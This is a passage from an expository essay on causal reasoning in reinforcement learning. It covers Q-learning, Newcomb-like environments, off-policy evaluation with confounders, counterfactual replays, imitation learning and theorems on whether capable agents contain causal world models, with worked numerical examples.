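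Their example is a player close to the goal who shoots if she is healthy and doesn't if she is injured. Half the players are healthy. A healthy player scores with half her shots, and an injured one would never score. A coach who can't see injuries will observe that half of all shots go in. If he ordered everyone to shoot, only a quarter of shots would go in. Health is a hidden common cause of shooting and scoring, so the coach's conditional probability differs from the interventional one. The player knows whether she is injured, so for her both probabilities are one half if she is healthy and zero if she is not.

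A Q-learning agent is normally in the player's position. It chooses using the current state, its stored scores and perhaps a random number. If these include everything that influences both its choice and the reward, the results of an action in a given state show what the action does there. Schulte and Poupart prove that the agent's scores are then interventional whatever the true causal model is, and the agent doesn't have to be given that model. Their later paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), states the condition more generally. The learner must be able to carry out the policy that produced the data, so it must observe everything that policy uses.

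Evidential decision theorists relied on a similar condition when they assumed that Cheryl notices the craving that inclines her towards a banana. People may not know all their reasons for acting, but an engineer can usually list a program's inputs.

The agent relies on a causal fact about how its data arose, even though it doesn't store causal knowledge. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) show what can happen when that fact doesn't hold, using an example with two states and two actions where the best policy is to match the action to the state. A learner that only watched another agent, and treated the records as its own experience, would conclude that it should always do the opposite. They also prove that no one could detect the mistake from the records alone.

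Learning the value of actions by trying them still doesn't let an agent answer questions asked in hindsight, like Ted's about asbestos. Schulte and Poupart conclude that a player who shot and missed needs a causal model to work out whether a pass would have led to a goal.

### When the goal or the environment changes

Suppose the robot's owner now rates soup at 20. The correct score for going right is then 0.9 × 20 = 18, twice the score for going left. But the robot's table still lists 5.4 for going right, so it keeps fetching coffee. Telling it about the new rating doesn't help, because nothing in the table connects going right with soup. The robot has to go right and buy soup to learn the new score of 20, then go right again to raise the score for going right to 18.

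Q-learning is "model-free". A model-based agent instead stores where each door leads and what each machine sells, and calculates its scores when it needs them. Once it has the new rating, it calculates 18 for going right and changes course immediately. If somebody swaps the two machines, it can update that one fact and recalculate everything that depends on it. But it has to find out about the swap first, because a planner with an outdated model makes the same mistakes as the Q-learner.

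Watkins and Dayan describe a continuum between the two kinds of agent. An agent can remember its past steps and update its scores from them more than once. After the robot buys soup once and earns 20, it can replay an old memory of going through the right-hand door, which raises the score in the hall to 18 without another trip. An agent that replayed its memories endlessly would end up with the best policy for the sample of the world it had seen, just as a planner using the same sample would.

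Some planners use a model that predicts only what they need to score actions. MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by looking ahead with a learned model. The model learns to predict rewards, the values of positions and promising moves, but not what the board or screen will look like. A robot with such a model might predict that going right and pressing a certain button earns 6, without representing soup. It could plan several steps ahead, but it couldn't use the owner's new rating until it had pressed the button again and received 20. It could then use the new reward immediately when planning from the hall. How an agent can respond to a change in its goal therefore depends on whether its model predicts outcomes or only how good they are.

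Planning also takes time, and planning further ahead takes longer. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained a controller that repeatedly chooses between a fast policy, which maps each state directly to an action, and a planner that can look a shorter or longer way ahead. The fast policy, trained by imitation, was familiar with half of the tasks. The controller took account of the fast policy's uncertainty and reached its goals sooner than agents that always planned or never did. The experiments favour planning in unfamiliar states because they assume a planner that finds good actions everywhere. But Labiosa and Hanna also cite evidence that learned models work better than fast policies outside their training situations.

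*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that agents without a causal model may learn spurious correlations and do badly in new situations. This is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's result. For example, suppose the coffee machine always stands under a lamp during training, and the robot's neural network scores rooms by whether they have a lamp. Its scores will be correct until somebody moves the lamp to another room.

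### Environments that respond to the policy

So far the rewards have depended only on the state and the agent's action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments that also respond to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. They give the example of self-driving cars. If each car chose a careful or an aggressive style at random every day, and other drivers couldn't tell which, careful days would probably turn out better. But once people know that the cars always drive carefully, they may cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

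Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who knows the agent's policy but not the choice it will make on a given occasion. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The transparent box contains 5. The scores are:

Q(one box) = 10p

Q(both boxes) = 10p + 5

Average reward = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. But under any policy, taking both boxes scores 5 higher than taking one, so a learner with accurate scores moves towards taking both. As it does, p falls and the learner's average reward drops towards 5.

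Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest score available when the agent follows that policy. This is close to Jeffrey's idea of a decision that the agent would still want to carry out. They prove that any learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it comes to choose the highest-scoring action almost every time and its scores become accurate for any policy it settles on. On any other policy, it would eventually discover a better action and change. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

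This result depends on exploration. An agent that took one box and never explored could go on taking one box, because it would never learn what taking both pays. In ordinary environments, unlimited exploration guarantees that the agent finds the best policy, but here it prevents the agent from settling on that policy.

What the agent learns also depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. A Q-learner facing an accurate predictor of this kind would learn to take one box, because that pays more on average. If the predictor foresees even exploratory choices by reading the agent's random number generator, the generator is a hidden common cause of the act and the contents of the box. Schulte and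 Poupart's condition then fails, and the agent learns news values instead of interventional ones.

### Learners that never settle

Some value-based learners don't converge. In Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 for surviving and nothing for dying, and Death knows the agent's policy. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each of the two cities half the time, for an average of 5. A common kind of learner can't settle on this policy because it takes the highest-scoring action except for a small probability ε of exploring. Its average reward is 20 × ε × (1 − ε), or about 0.2 when ε is .01. This average approaches zero as exploration fades, because Death nearly always finds the agent.

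Softmax learners do better because they give each action a probability that increases with its score. They concentrate on the best action only gradually, as a setting called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which Death sometimes spares people in Aleppo, and the best policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem on which softmax learners fail. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but whenever the agent gets close to this policy, what it learns tends to push it away again.

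Something similar seems to happen in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and a loss subtracts ten times as many points as a win adds. An agent that has mostly played rock finds that paper scores best and switches to it, which later makes scissors look best. In simulations the agents kept cycling, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues believe the cycling never stops but haven't proved it.

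### Scoring policies instead of actions

All these learners assign scores to actions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that instead scored whole policies would give 10 to always taking one box and 5 to always taking both. It would choose always to take one box, which a causal decision theorist would reject.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that scores each policy by its result in the worst case the agent considers possible, then picks the policy with the best score. In Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above .55, which is the best policy. But the agent learns nothing in this test, because it starts with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

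Other researchers study the same difficulty under the name "performative reinforcement learning". They call a policy stable if it is the best one in the environment that results from using it, which is much like being ratifiable. The usual way to find a stable policy is to train a policy, let the environment respond, and train again. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that a stable policy can be worse than the optimal one, which earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it. Their method varies the policy slightly, estimates how the reward changes after the environment responds, and moves the policy in the better direction. They prove that it finds the optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for random behaviour is large enough compared with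 the response.

Without assuming that the environment responds smoothly, Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can always reach *local* stability if it may choose at random among several policies. Local stability means that no alternative looks better when we weight each state by how often the agent's current policies visit it. *Global* stability requires that no alternative would be better in the states that the alternative itself would lead to, and in some environments no mixture of policies comes close to this. An agent can therefore be locally stable while rejecting a policy whose advantages lie in states the agent rarely visits.

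In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. An agent's reward can then depend on how it would act in a situation it never meets, so it can't learn the effect by trying actions there.

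## Scoring an untried policy from records of other behaviour

The drinks robot could find out how much its owner now valued soup only by buying it again. A hospital can't let a program learn by trying treatments on patients, but it has records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how well a different policy would do. Perhaps nobody has ever followed that policy, though most of its individual actions may appear in the records.

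### Weighting the records

The standard method is importance weighting, which *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (2023) traces to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. For n recorded decisions, the estimated value of the new policy is

V(new) = (1/n) × Σ_i [new(a_i given s_i) / old(a_i given s_i)] × r_i

Here s_i is the situation in record i, a_i is the action and r_i is the reward. The ratio is the new policy's probability of taking that action in that situation, divided by the old policy's. If the new policy would take an action twice as often, the recorded results of that action count double, and if it would never take the action, those results have zero weight.

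The estimate is right on average under two conditions. First, in each situation, the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new policy would take there. Researchers call this overlap or positivity. Second, there must be no hidden factor that affects both the action and the outcome, like the injuries the coach couldn't see when he watched players shoot.

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors gave a drug to 90 per cent of the severe patients and 10 per cent of the mild ones.

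| | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe patients | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| 1,000 mild patients | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 765 (85%) |

The drug helps both groups, but overall only 54.5 per cent of the treated patients recovered, compared with 79.5 per cent of the untreated ones, because doctors gave it mostly to people who were very ill. An evidential decision theorist who knew nothing about severity would use these overall figures, which make the drug look harmful. If doctors treated everyone, .5 × .50 + .5 × .95 = 72.5 per cent would recover, compared with .5 × .30 + .5 × .85 = 57.5 per cent if they treated nobody.

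Importance weighting recovers both numbers if the records include severity. To score the policy of treating everyone, we give each treated severe patient a weight of 1/.9, each treated mild patient a weight of 1/.1, and each untreated patient a weight of zero. The policy of treating nobody works the same way with the untreated patients:

V(treat everyone) = (450/.9 + 95/.1) / 2,000 = .725

V(treat nobody) = (30/.1 + 765/.9) / 2,000 = .575

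The 95 mild patients who recovered after treatment now stand for 950, which makes up for how rarely doctors treated people like them.

If nobody recorded severity, we know only that the old policy treated half of the patients. Every weight is then 1/.5 = 2, and the estimates are 545 × 2 / 2,000 = .545 and 795 × 2 / 2,000 = .795. Weighting has reproduced the misleading raw figures, and more records would not correct them.

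This method assumes that severity was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' decisions and recovery. That is a causal assumption, even though the method requires no knowledge of how the disease or the drug works. If the doctors also withheld the drug from frail patients, .725 and .575 could be wrong too, and we couldn't tell from the records.

### When the records fall short

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) concentrates on overlap because nobody can test for hidden common causes from the data. Even overlap is hard to judge when the old policy is unknown, as it usually is with doctors. Its method estimates the old policy by comparing each patient with typical past cases, so that a medical expert can see which kinds of patient get very large weights.

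Where overlap fails completely, the records contain no information about the rewards. According to *DOLCE* (2025), common remedies such as dropping the uncovered cases make the estimate more stable, but usually by changing the population it describes. If no doctor had ever given the drug to a mild patient, for example, we could still estimate its effect on severe ones, but that estimate wouldn't tell us the effect of treating everyone.

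Long sequences of decisions cause a similar problem, because the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose each episode has 20 steps, with two possible actions at each, and the old policy chose at random. Only about one episode in a million will match a given fixed policy at every step, and its weight will be about a million. The estimate then depends on the few episodes that happen to match.

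*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) divides existing estimators into those that learn action values from the records, those that use importance weights, and those that combine the two. None of them can handle a hidden common cause. The paper's own method needs an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only by influencing the action. In the hospital, this might be whether a delivery of the drug arrived that morning.

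Another approach is to calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a result. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) computes worst-case bounds given a limit, Γ, on how much the hidden factor can multiply the odds of an action. In one of its examples, the method could establish that an adaptive policy was better for Γ up to 2.78, whereas a cruder method could do so only up to 1.32. In the treatment example, severity raises the odds of treatment from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so neither method could establish such a finding if the hidden factor were that strong.

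### Actions the records lack

Many learners that work from fixed records apply the Q-learning update to those records repeatedly, without importance weights, and then take whichever action has the highest score. This tends to make them overrate actions that nobody tried.

Suppose a new robot learns only from its predecessor's records. The machine in the right-hand room has a third button, which does nothing and which the old robot never pressed. The new robot's neural network still produces a score for that button, in this case 12. The update multiplies the highest score in the room by 0.9, so the score for going right becomes 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. That is higher than the 9 for going left to get coffee, so the robot goes right and presses the third button. A robot that could learn by trying would get nothing, lower the score and go back to fetching coffee, but a robot that learns only from the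 records can't correct the score this way.

This can happen even if the guesses aren't too high on average. If the network guesses 12 for one untried button and −3 for another, the update uses the 12 and ignores the −3. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call such mistakes extrapolation error. They also prove that a learner that stores its scores in a table finds the best policy for an imaginary world in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial score.

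Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot. In one, two copies of the same learning program trained on identical data, but only one copy had chosen the actions that produced the data. The other copy performed far worse in every trial. In another experiment, a learner trained on a million steps taken by an expert. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert didn't take, and the scores it assigned to actions rose without limit.

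Large systems have to guess the scores of some actions because they encounter too many situations to have records of every action in each. When scores are weighted sums of features, estimating a few weights takes far less data than filling in a table of every action's score in every situation, but a mistake about one feature affects every action that has it (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

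*SMAC* (2026) lists three common remedies: training the policy to stay close to the recorded actions, keeping unseen actions out of the update, and lowering the scores of unseen actions. Fujimoto and colleagues used the first, with a second network that proposes only actions resembling those in the data. They prove that, in a world without randomness, the tabular version of their method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data when starting from any recorded situation.

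Lowering the scores is known as pessimism. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, the learner ranks actions by

pessimistic score = estimated score − penalty

where the penalty is large if the records contain few similar cases. With a penalty of 10/√n for n records, for example, an action with 400 records loses 0.5 and one with four records loses 5. The survey adds that such a learner does well as long as the records cover what the best policy would do, even if they cover little else.

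Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build pessimism into training by lowering the scores of actions that the current policy favours and raising the scores of recorded ones. They prove that, if this adjustment is strong enough, the policy's estimated value is below its true value with high probability. In tests, the method often obtained two to five times as much reward as earlier methods. For simplicity, though, the proof assumes that the old policy took every action at least occasionally in each recorded situation, so it covers rare actions better than actions that were never taken.

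A pessimistic score is a sensible response to ignorance, but it contains no information about what the action would do. A pessimistic diner would give the same low score to petrol and to an excellent dish that no customer had ordered. Pessimism also does not help with a hidden common cause. If the records omit severity, the hospital has 1,000 records of treatment and 1,000 of no treatment, so both penalties are small and the learner still withholds the drug.

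### Replaying an episode

An alternative to reweighting old episodes is to work out how each would have gone under the new policy. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) does this with a structural causal model, in which background variables supply all the randomness and fixed rules determine everything else. Its example is Alice, who took one of two job offers and has since learned a lot about both companies. She can infer what the companies were like all along, keep those facts fixed, and work out how the other job would have turned out. The same steps answered Cheryl's question at noon about her banana.

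Buesing and colleagues used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, to test whether they could estimate how well a trained policy would do from records of a player who moved at random. At each step, any given square had only a 10 per cent chance of being visible to the program. Importance weighting missed the true value by more than 80 per cent, because random play hardly ever resembles good play. A model that generated new puzzles and ran the policy on them also did badly, because many of its puzzles had no solution. Their method, which inferred each puzzle's layout from a recorded episode and then ran the trained policy on that layout, gave accurate estimates.

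The question was still how well the policy would do on average in future. Buesing and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, the average over replays equals the result of an intervention. Replaying helped because real episodes supplied realistic puzzles. The test favoured the method because the program already had the rules of the game, its models had access to the full layouts during training, and there were no hidden common causes.

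In Sokoban, each push has a definite result. When results are partly random, Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that even complete knowledge of the probabilities doesn't settle what a replay would produce. In their example, there are four outcomes, and two actions give them these probabilities:

| Outcome | Recorded action | Other action |
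|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | 0 |
| 2 | .25 | .25 |
| 3 | .30 | .25 |
| 4 | .20 | .50 |

Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 determines what either action would produce, and each outcome occupies a stretch of that range as long as its probability under that action. If the stretches lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the recorded action produces outcome 2 for any number between .25 and .5, and the other action would certainly have produced outcome 3 for those numbers. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same numbers still give outcome 2 under the recorded action, but the other action would certainly have produced outcome 4. Each action has the same outcome probabilities under either order, so no experiment can distinguish the two orders.

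Oberst and Sontag find the answer "3" odd, because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of 2 unchanged. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which a replay may switch to a new outcome only if that outcome has become more likely relative to the one that occurred. This allows 4 and excludes 3. Their "Gumbel-max" model, which satisfies the condition, adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. A replay changes the probabilities but keeps random numbers that fit what happened. The condition is plausible, but no data can confirm it.

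They used replays to look for faults in a policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In their simulation, the doctors could see everything about the patients, but the records left out glucose levels and diabetes. Importance weighting rated the learned policy above the doctors, though it was much worse. The replays overrated it just as much on average, but they also showed which patients it would supposedly have saved. One of these patients had actually died, with dangerously low glucose. The learned policy would have stopped her treatment, and the model predicted that she would soon go home, because patients whose other vital signs were normal usually did when treatment stopped. A doctor who looked at her chart would see that the prediction was wrong.

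More recent work reports ranges instead of relying on one causal model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) bounds the result of a replay across all the causal models that fit the known probabilities. It adds two assumptions, including counterfactual stability, to keep the bounds narrow enough to be useful. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data. In a simulated grid world, the best policy had a true value of 333. The replay bounds averaged 249 and 387 when the probabilities were known exactly, and 183 and 398 when they were estimated from 10,000 recorded paths.

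Even with unlimited data, a range of 249 to 387 remains, just as knowing the exact risks still left a range for the probability that asbestos caused Ted's cancer. Any causal model that fits the data would give an average of 333 over all the recorded paths, but the models give different results for particular occasions. The range therefore doesn't affect the choice between policies, but it matters for working out which decisions caused a failure. In one recorded path that ended in a fire, Lally and colleagues found that changing one action would have avoided the fire in most replays, but reaching the goal in most replays required changing two. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary.

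### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Imitation avoids scoring, because the learner just predicts what an expert would do next and does it. Language models learn in a similar way when they train on text people have written. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can go wrong if the expert knew something the learner doesn't.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. These predictions are correct for the expert. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. If it treats the choice as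 an intervention, it still assigns each box a probability of one half of containing the prize.

The mistake can persist even when the model gets feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability .6 and each of the others with probability .1. Suppose an imitator starts with a probability of .2 for each arm being the best and happens to pull arm 3. If it treats the pull as evidence, its probability for arm 3 rises at once to

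.2 × .6 / (.2 × .6 + .8 × .1) = .6

If the arm then gives no reward, the probability falls to a third, which is still higher than before the pull. An imitator that treats its pull as an intervention learns only from the failure, and its probability for arm 3 drops from .2 to about .08. In three simulated runs of 20 pulls each, the first kind of imitator mostly stuck to a wrong arm in two runs, while the second kind found the best arm in all three.

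Each word a language model produces is an action. If the model treats its own earlier words as a well-informed person's, it may grow more confident in something it made up. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and an expert then indicates what she would have done at that point. The expert must be present during training, because in a fixed set of records her next move may depend on a hidden fact that doesn't fit what the model just did. They add that the problem is negligible when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

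### What passive training can teach

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a program could learn to experiment just by studying other people's experiments. They created systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A program learned to imitate the expert from records alone.

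D never influenced E in the training records, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test, where the program could carry out its own interventions. The program discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlations or on repeating whatever had worked best. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen tested.

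This doesn't contradict the box example, because only the expert in that example acted on secret knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues' expert started each episode without knowing the links and found them through experiments whose results the learner could also see.

The result also qualifies Pearl's argument that systems which only fit data can't get beyond association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data can include records of interventions, such as published experiments and the many online accounts of what people changed and what happened. Explanations helped too. When the correct object in a task always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, the records couldn't show which feature mattered. Programs that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape. After seeing four examples of an experimental strategy, Chinchilla, an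 older language model trained only to predict text, applied it to a feature that had never been the correct one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues think passive training is worse than acting. Their causal systems were small, and the programs had to intervene during the test to succeed. They expect more reliable causal strategies from models that also train on their own actions, as many deployed language models do.

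### Predicting a future and comparing futures

Some robots that learn by imitation first predict what will happen next, often as a short video, and then infer the action that goes with it. It is tempting to think that such a robot weighs up consequences. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that, with ideal training, it ends up with the same policy as a robot that copies actions directly. If h is what the robot has seen so far, a is an action and y is a future, then

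Σ_y P(y given h) × P(a given h and y) = P(a given h)

The hospital records illustrate this when they leave out severity. Overall, 67 per cent of patients recovered. Doctors had treated about 41 per cent of those who recovered and 69 per cent of those who didn't. Suppose an imitator predicts whether each patient will recover, then treats patients at the doctors' rate for the predicted outcome. It treats .67 × .41 + .33 × .69 = 50 per cent of patients, the same share as the doctors. But it has no data on who is severely ill, so only 65 per cent of its patients would recover, compared with 67 per cent of the doctors' patients.

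Conditioning the imitator on a good outcome makes things worse. It would then treat only 41 per cent of patients, because most of those who recovered had mild cases that doctors had left untreated. Ortega and colleagues warn against this technique in general, because choosing a goal doesn't provide evidence about hidden facts.

Yu contrasts these imitators with a policy based on a world model, an internal representation of how the environment responds to actions. Like the model-based robot, such a policy predicts what would follow each candidate action and picks the best one. If the records include severity, it would treat everyone and 72.5 per cent would recover, whereas an imitator would at best match the doctors' 67 per cent.

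The difference is how the system uses its predictions, and an imitator may already contain the numbers needed for a comparison. By Bayes' rule, the probability of recovery given treatment is .67 × .41 / .5, or about .545. This is the same misleading raw figure as before. Reversing the prediction gives a causal forecast only if the records meet the same two conditions as importance weighting.

Yu also measures how much a learner can lose when an action is missing from the records. Suppose a demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2, and nobody has tried action 1. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the records are the same in both. A learner that takes action 1 with probability p loses (1 − p)/2 compared with the best choice in the first world, and p/2 in the second. Whatever p is, the learner loses at least 1/4 in one of the worlds.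 An imitator and a pessimistic learner that keeps to the recorded action never take action 1, so each loses 1/2 in the first world. A learner allowed to try action 1 once finds out which world it is in and can choose correctly from then on.

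## Whether a capable agent must contain a causal model

Yu's learner had to try an action before it could score that action reliably. Other researchers instead assume that an agent already performs well in a wide range of situations, however it was trained, and ask what information its choices must then contain.

People have long disagreed about whether a capable agent must contain a causal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Pearl argued that machines need causal models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 does not prove that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, though people often cite it as proof. The theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions,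 a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

Two theorems from Google DeepMind come closer to answering this question. One is about agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the other about agents that can pursue many different goals.

### Coping with a changed environment

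Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a score. The score depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment, which may have causes of their own. An outsider can intervene on any of these variables, for example by fixing its value or swapping "yes" and "no". The outsider can also apply one intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time. The agent knows which change the outsider has made but can't practise in the changed environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best expected score available.

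A thermostat would fail this kind of test. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the score. It affects the score directly, as when a doctor gets a point for a correct diagnosis.
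- The best way to choose depends on how probable the different states of the environment are.
- The outsider knows the scoring rule.

If the agent has zero regret under every such change, its choices determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score, directly or indirectly. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and it may lack some weak causal links. There are exceptions, but they are so finely tuned that a randomly drawn environment has zero probability of being one. For example, one variable might affect the spread of another but not its average, when only the average matters to the score.

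Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which one works, and the agent scores by curing the patient. To add some figures, suppose that drug A cures 80 per cent of patients with strain 1 of a disease and nobody with strain 2. Drug B works only against strain 2, and we don't know how often. We give patients strain 1 with probability α, tell the agent what α is, and watch its choices as α varies. The agent should be indifferent when

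.8 × α = b × (1 − α)

where b is the cure rate of drug B against strain 2. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 1/3, then b must be .4. When α is .9 the agent always rejects drug B, but the switch shows how well it takes drug B to work.

The same trick can reveal causal links. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who must sort them by risk without experimenting first. Suppose she scores a point each time she correctly forecasts whether a patient will develop a complication. In a thought experiment, an outsider gives a drug to a fraction q of the patients and directly causes the complication in the rest. She knows q but not who is in which group. If a patient given the drug has probability p of a complication, then a patient picked at random has probability qp + (1 − q), and she should forecast a complication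 when this exceeds one half. If her forecast changes at q = .625, then p = .2. If the outsider repeats the procedure without the drug and her forecast changes at q = .83, then p is about .4. We can infer from her forecasts that the drug halves the risk.

The general proof works backwards from the variables that affect the score directly. The outsider holds every variable but one fixed, uses switches like these to compute the probabilities of the remaining one, and then changes one of the fixed variables. If the probabilities change, that variable is a direct cause of the remaining one.

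Cheryl's choice of breakfast violates the second assumption. She should eat the banana however common the deficiency is, so an outsider couldn't learn how common it is from watching her. The same goes for someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When one option is better in every circumstance, an agent can choose perfectly without knowing how likely each circumstance is.

The theorem assumes that the agent has low regret under every intervention on every relevant variable. This is a strong assumption, so it is not surprising that such an agent must know about causes. It is more surprising how much the outsider can infer from a single decision, including how variables that the agent never observes influence each other. Richens and Everitt also use the theorem to set a limit on learning. If an agent's training data fit several causal models, no method of training on those data alone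 can guarantee good choices under all these interventions.

### Pursuing many goals

The assumption that decisions don't change the environment suits diagnoses and forecasts but not a robot that walks through doors. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. The 2025 theorem already covers agents that act on their environment, and it varies the agent's goal rather than the environment.

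The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving from state to state never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

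To see how goals can reveal probabilities, suppose the drinks robot's coffee machine has become unreliable, and each press of the button produces coffee with probability .7. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, and then get coffee on at most k of ten presses; or
- step right first, and then get coffee on more than k of ten presses.

It can't do both, so its first step commits it to one of them. A perfect robot picks the likelier alternative.

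| k | Chance of at most k coffees | Chance of more than k | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .15 | .85 | Right |
| 6 | .35 | .65 | Right |
| 7 | .62 | .38 | Left |
| 8 | .85 | .15 | Left |

The robot starts stepping left at k = 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from 7 and divide by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of .65. With 100 presses, the robot would switch at k = 70 and the estimate would be .695.

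The switch point is less precise when the robot is less reliable. If δ is .5, the robot may choose any alternative that is at least half as likely as the better one, so at k = 6 and k = 7 it may step either way. The switch can then come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can be anything from .55 to .75.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate. The theorem guarantees that

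|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten presses has depth 21, one for the first step and two for each press (pressing the button and getting the right result). The next table shows the largest possible error when P is one half, the hardest case.

| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = .5 | δ = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | .22 | .32 | .71 |
| 101 | .07 | .10 | .22 |
| 1,001 | .02 | .03 | .07 |

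An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 is as informative as a perfect agent on goals of depth 101. The formula is conservative for good agents, whose errors shrink faster than it implies as goals get longer.

It allows large relative errors for rare events. Suppose that pressing the button starts a fire once in 100 times. In 50 presses the chance of no fire is about .61, so a perfect robot always bets on few fires, as it would if fires were impossible. We therefore can't tell from its choices on goals of this length whether it knows about the danger. An agent may do well on many goals without representing a rare disaster that should lead it to reject an action.

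### Simpler goals and an experiment

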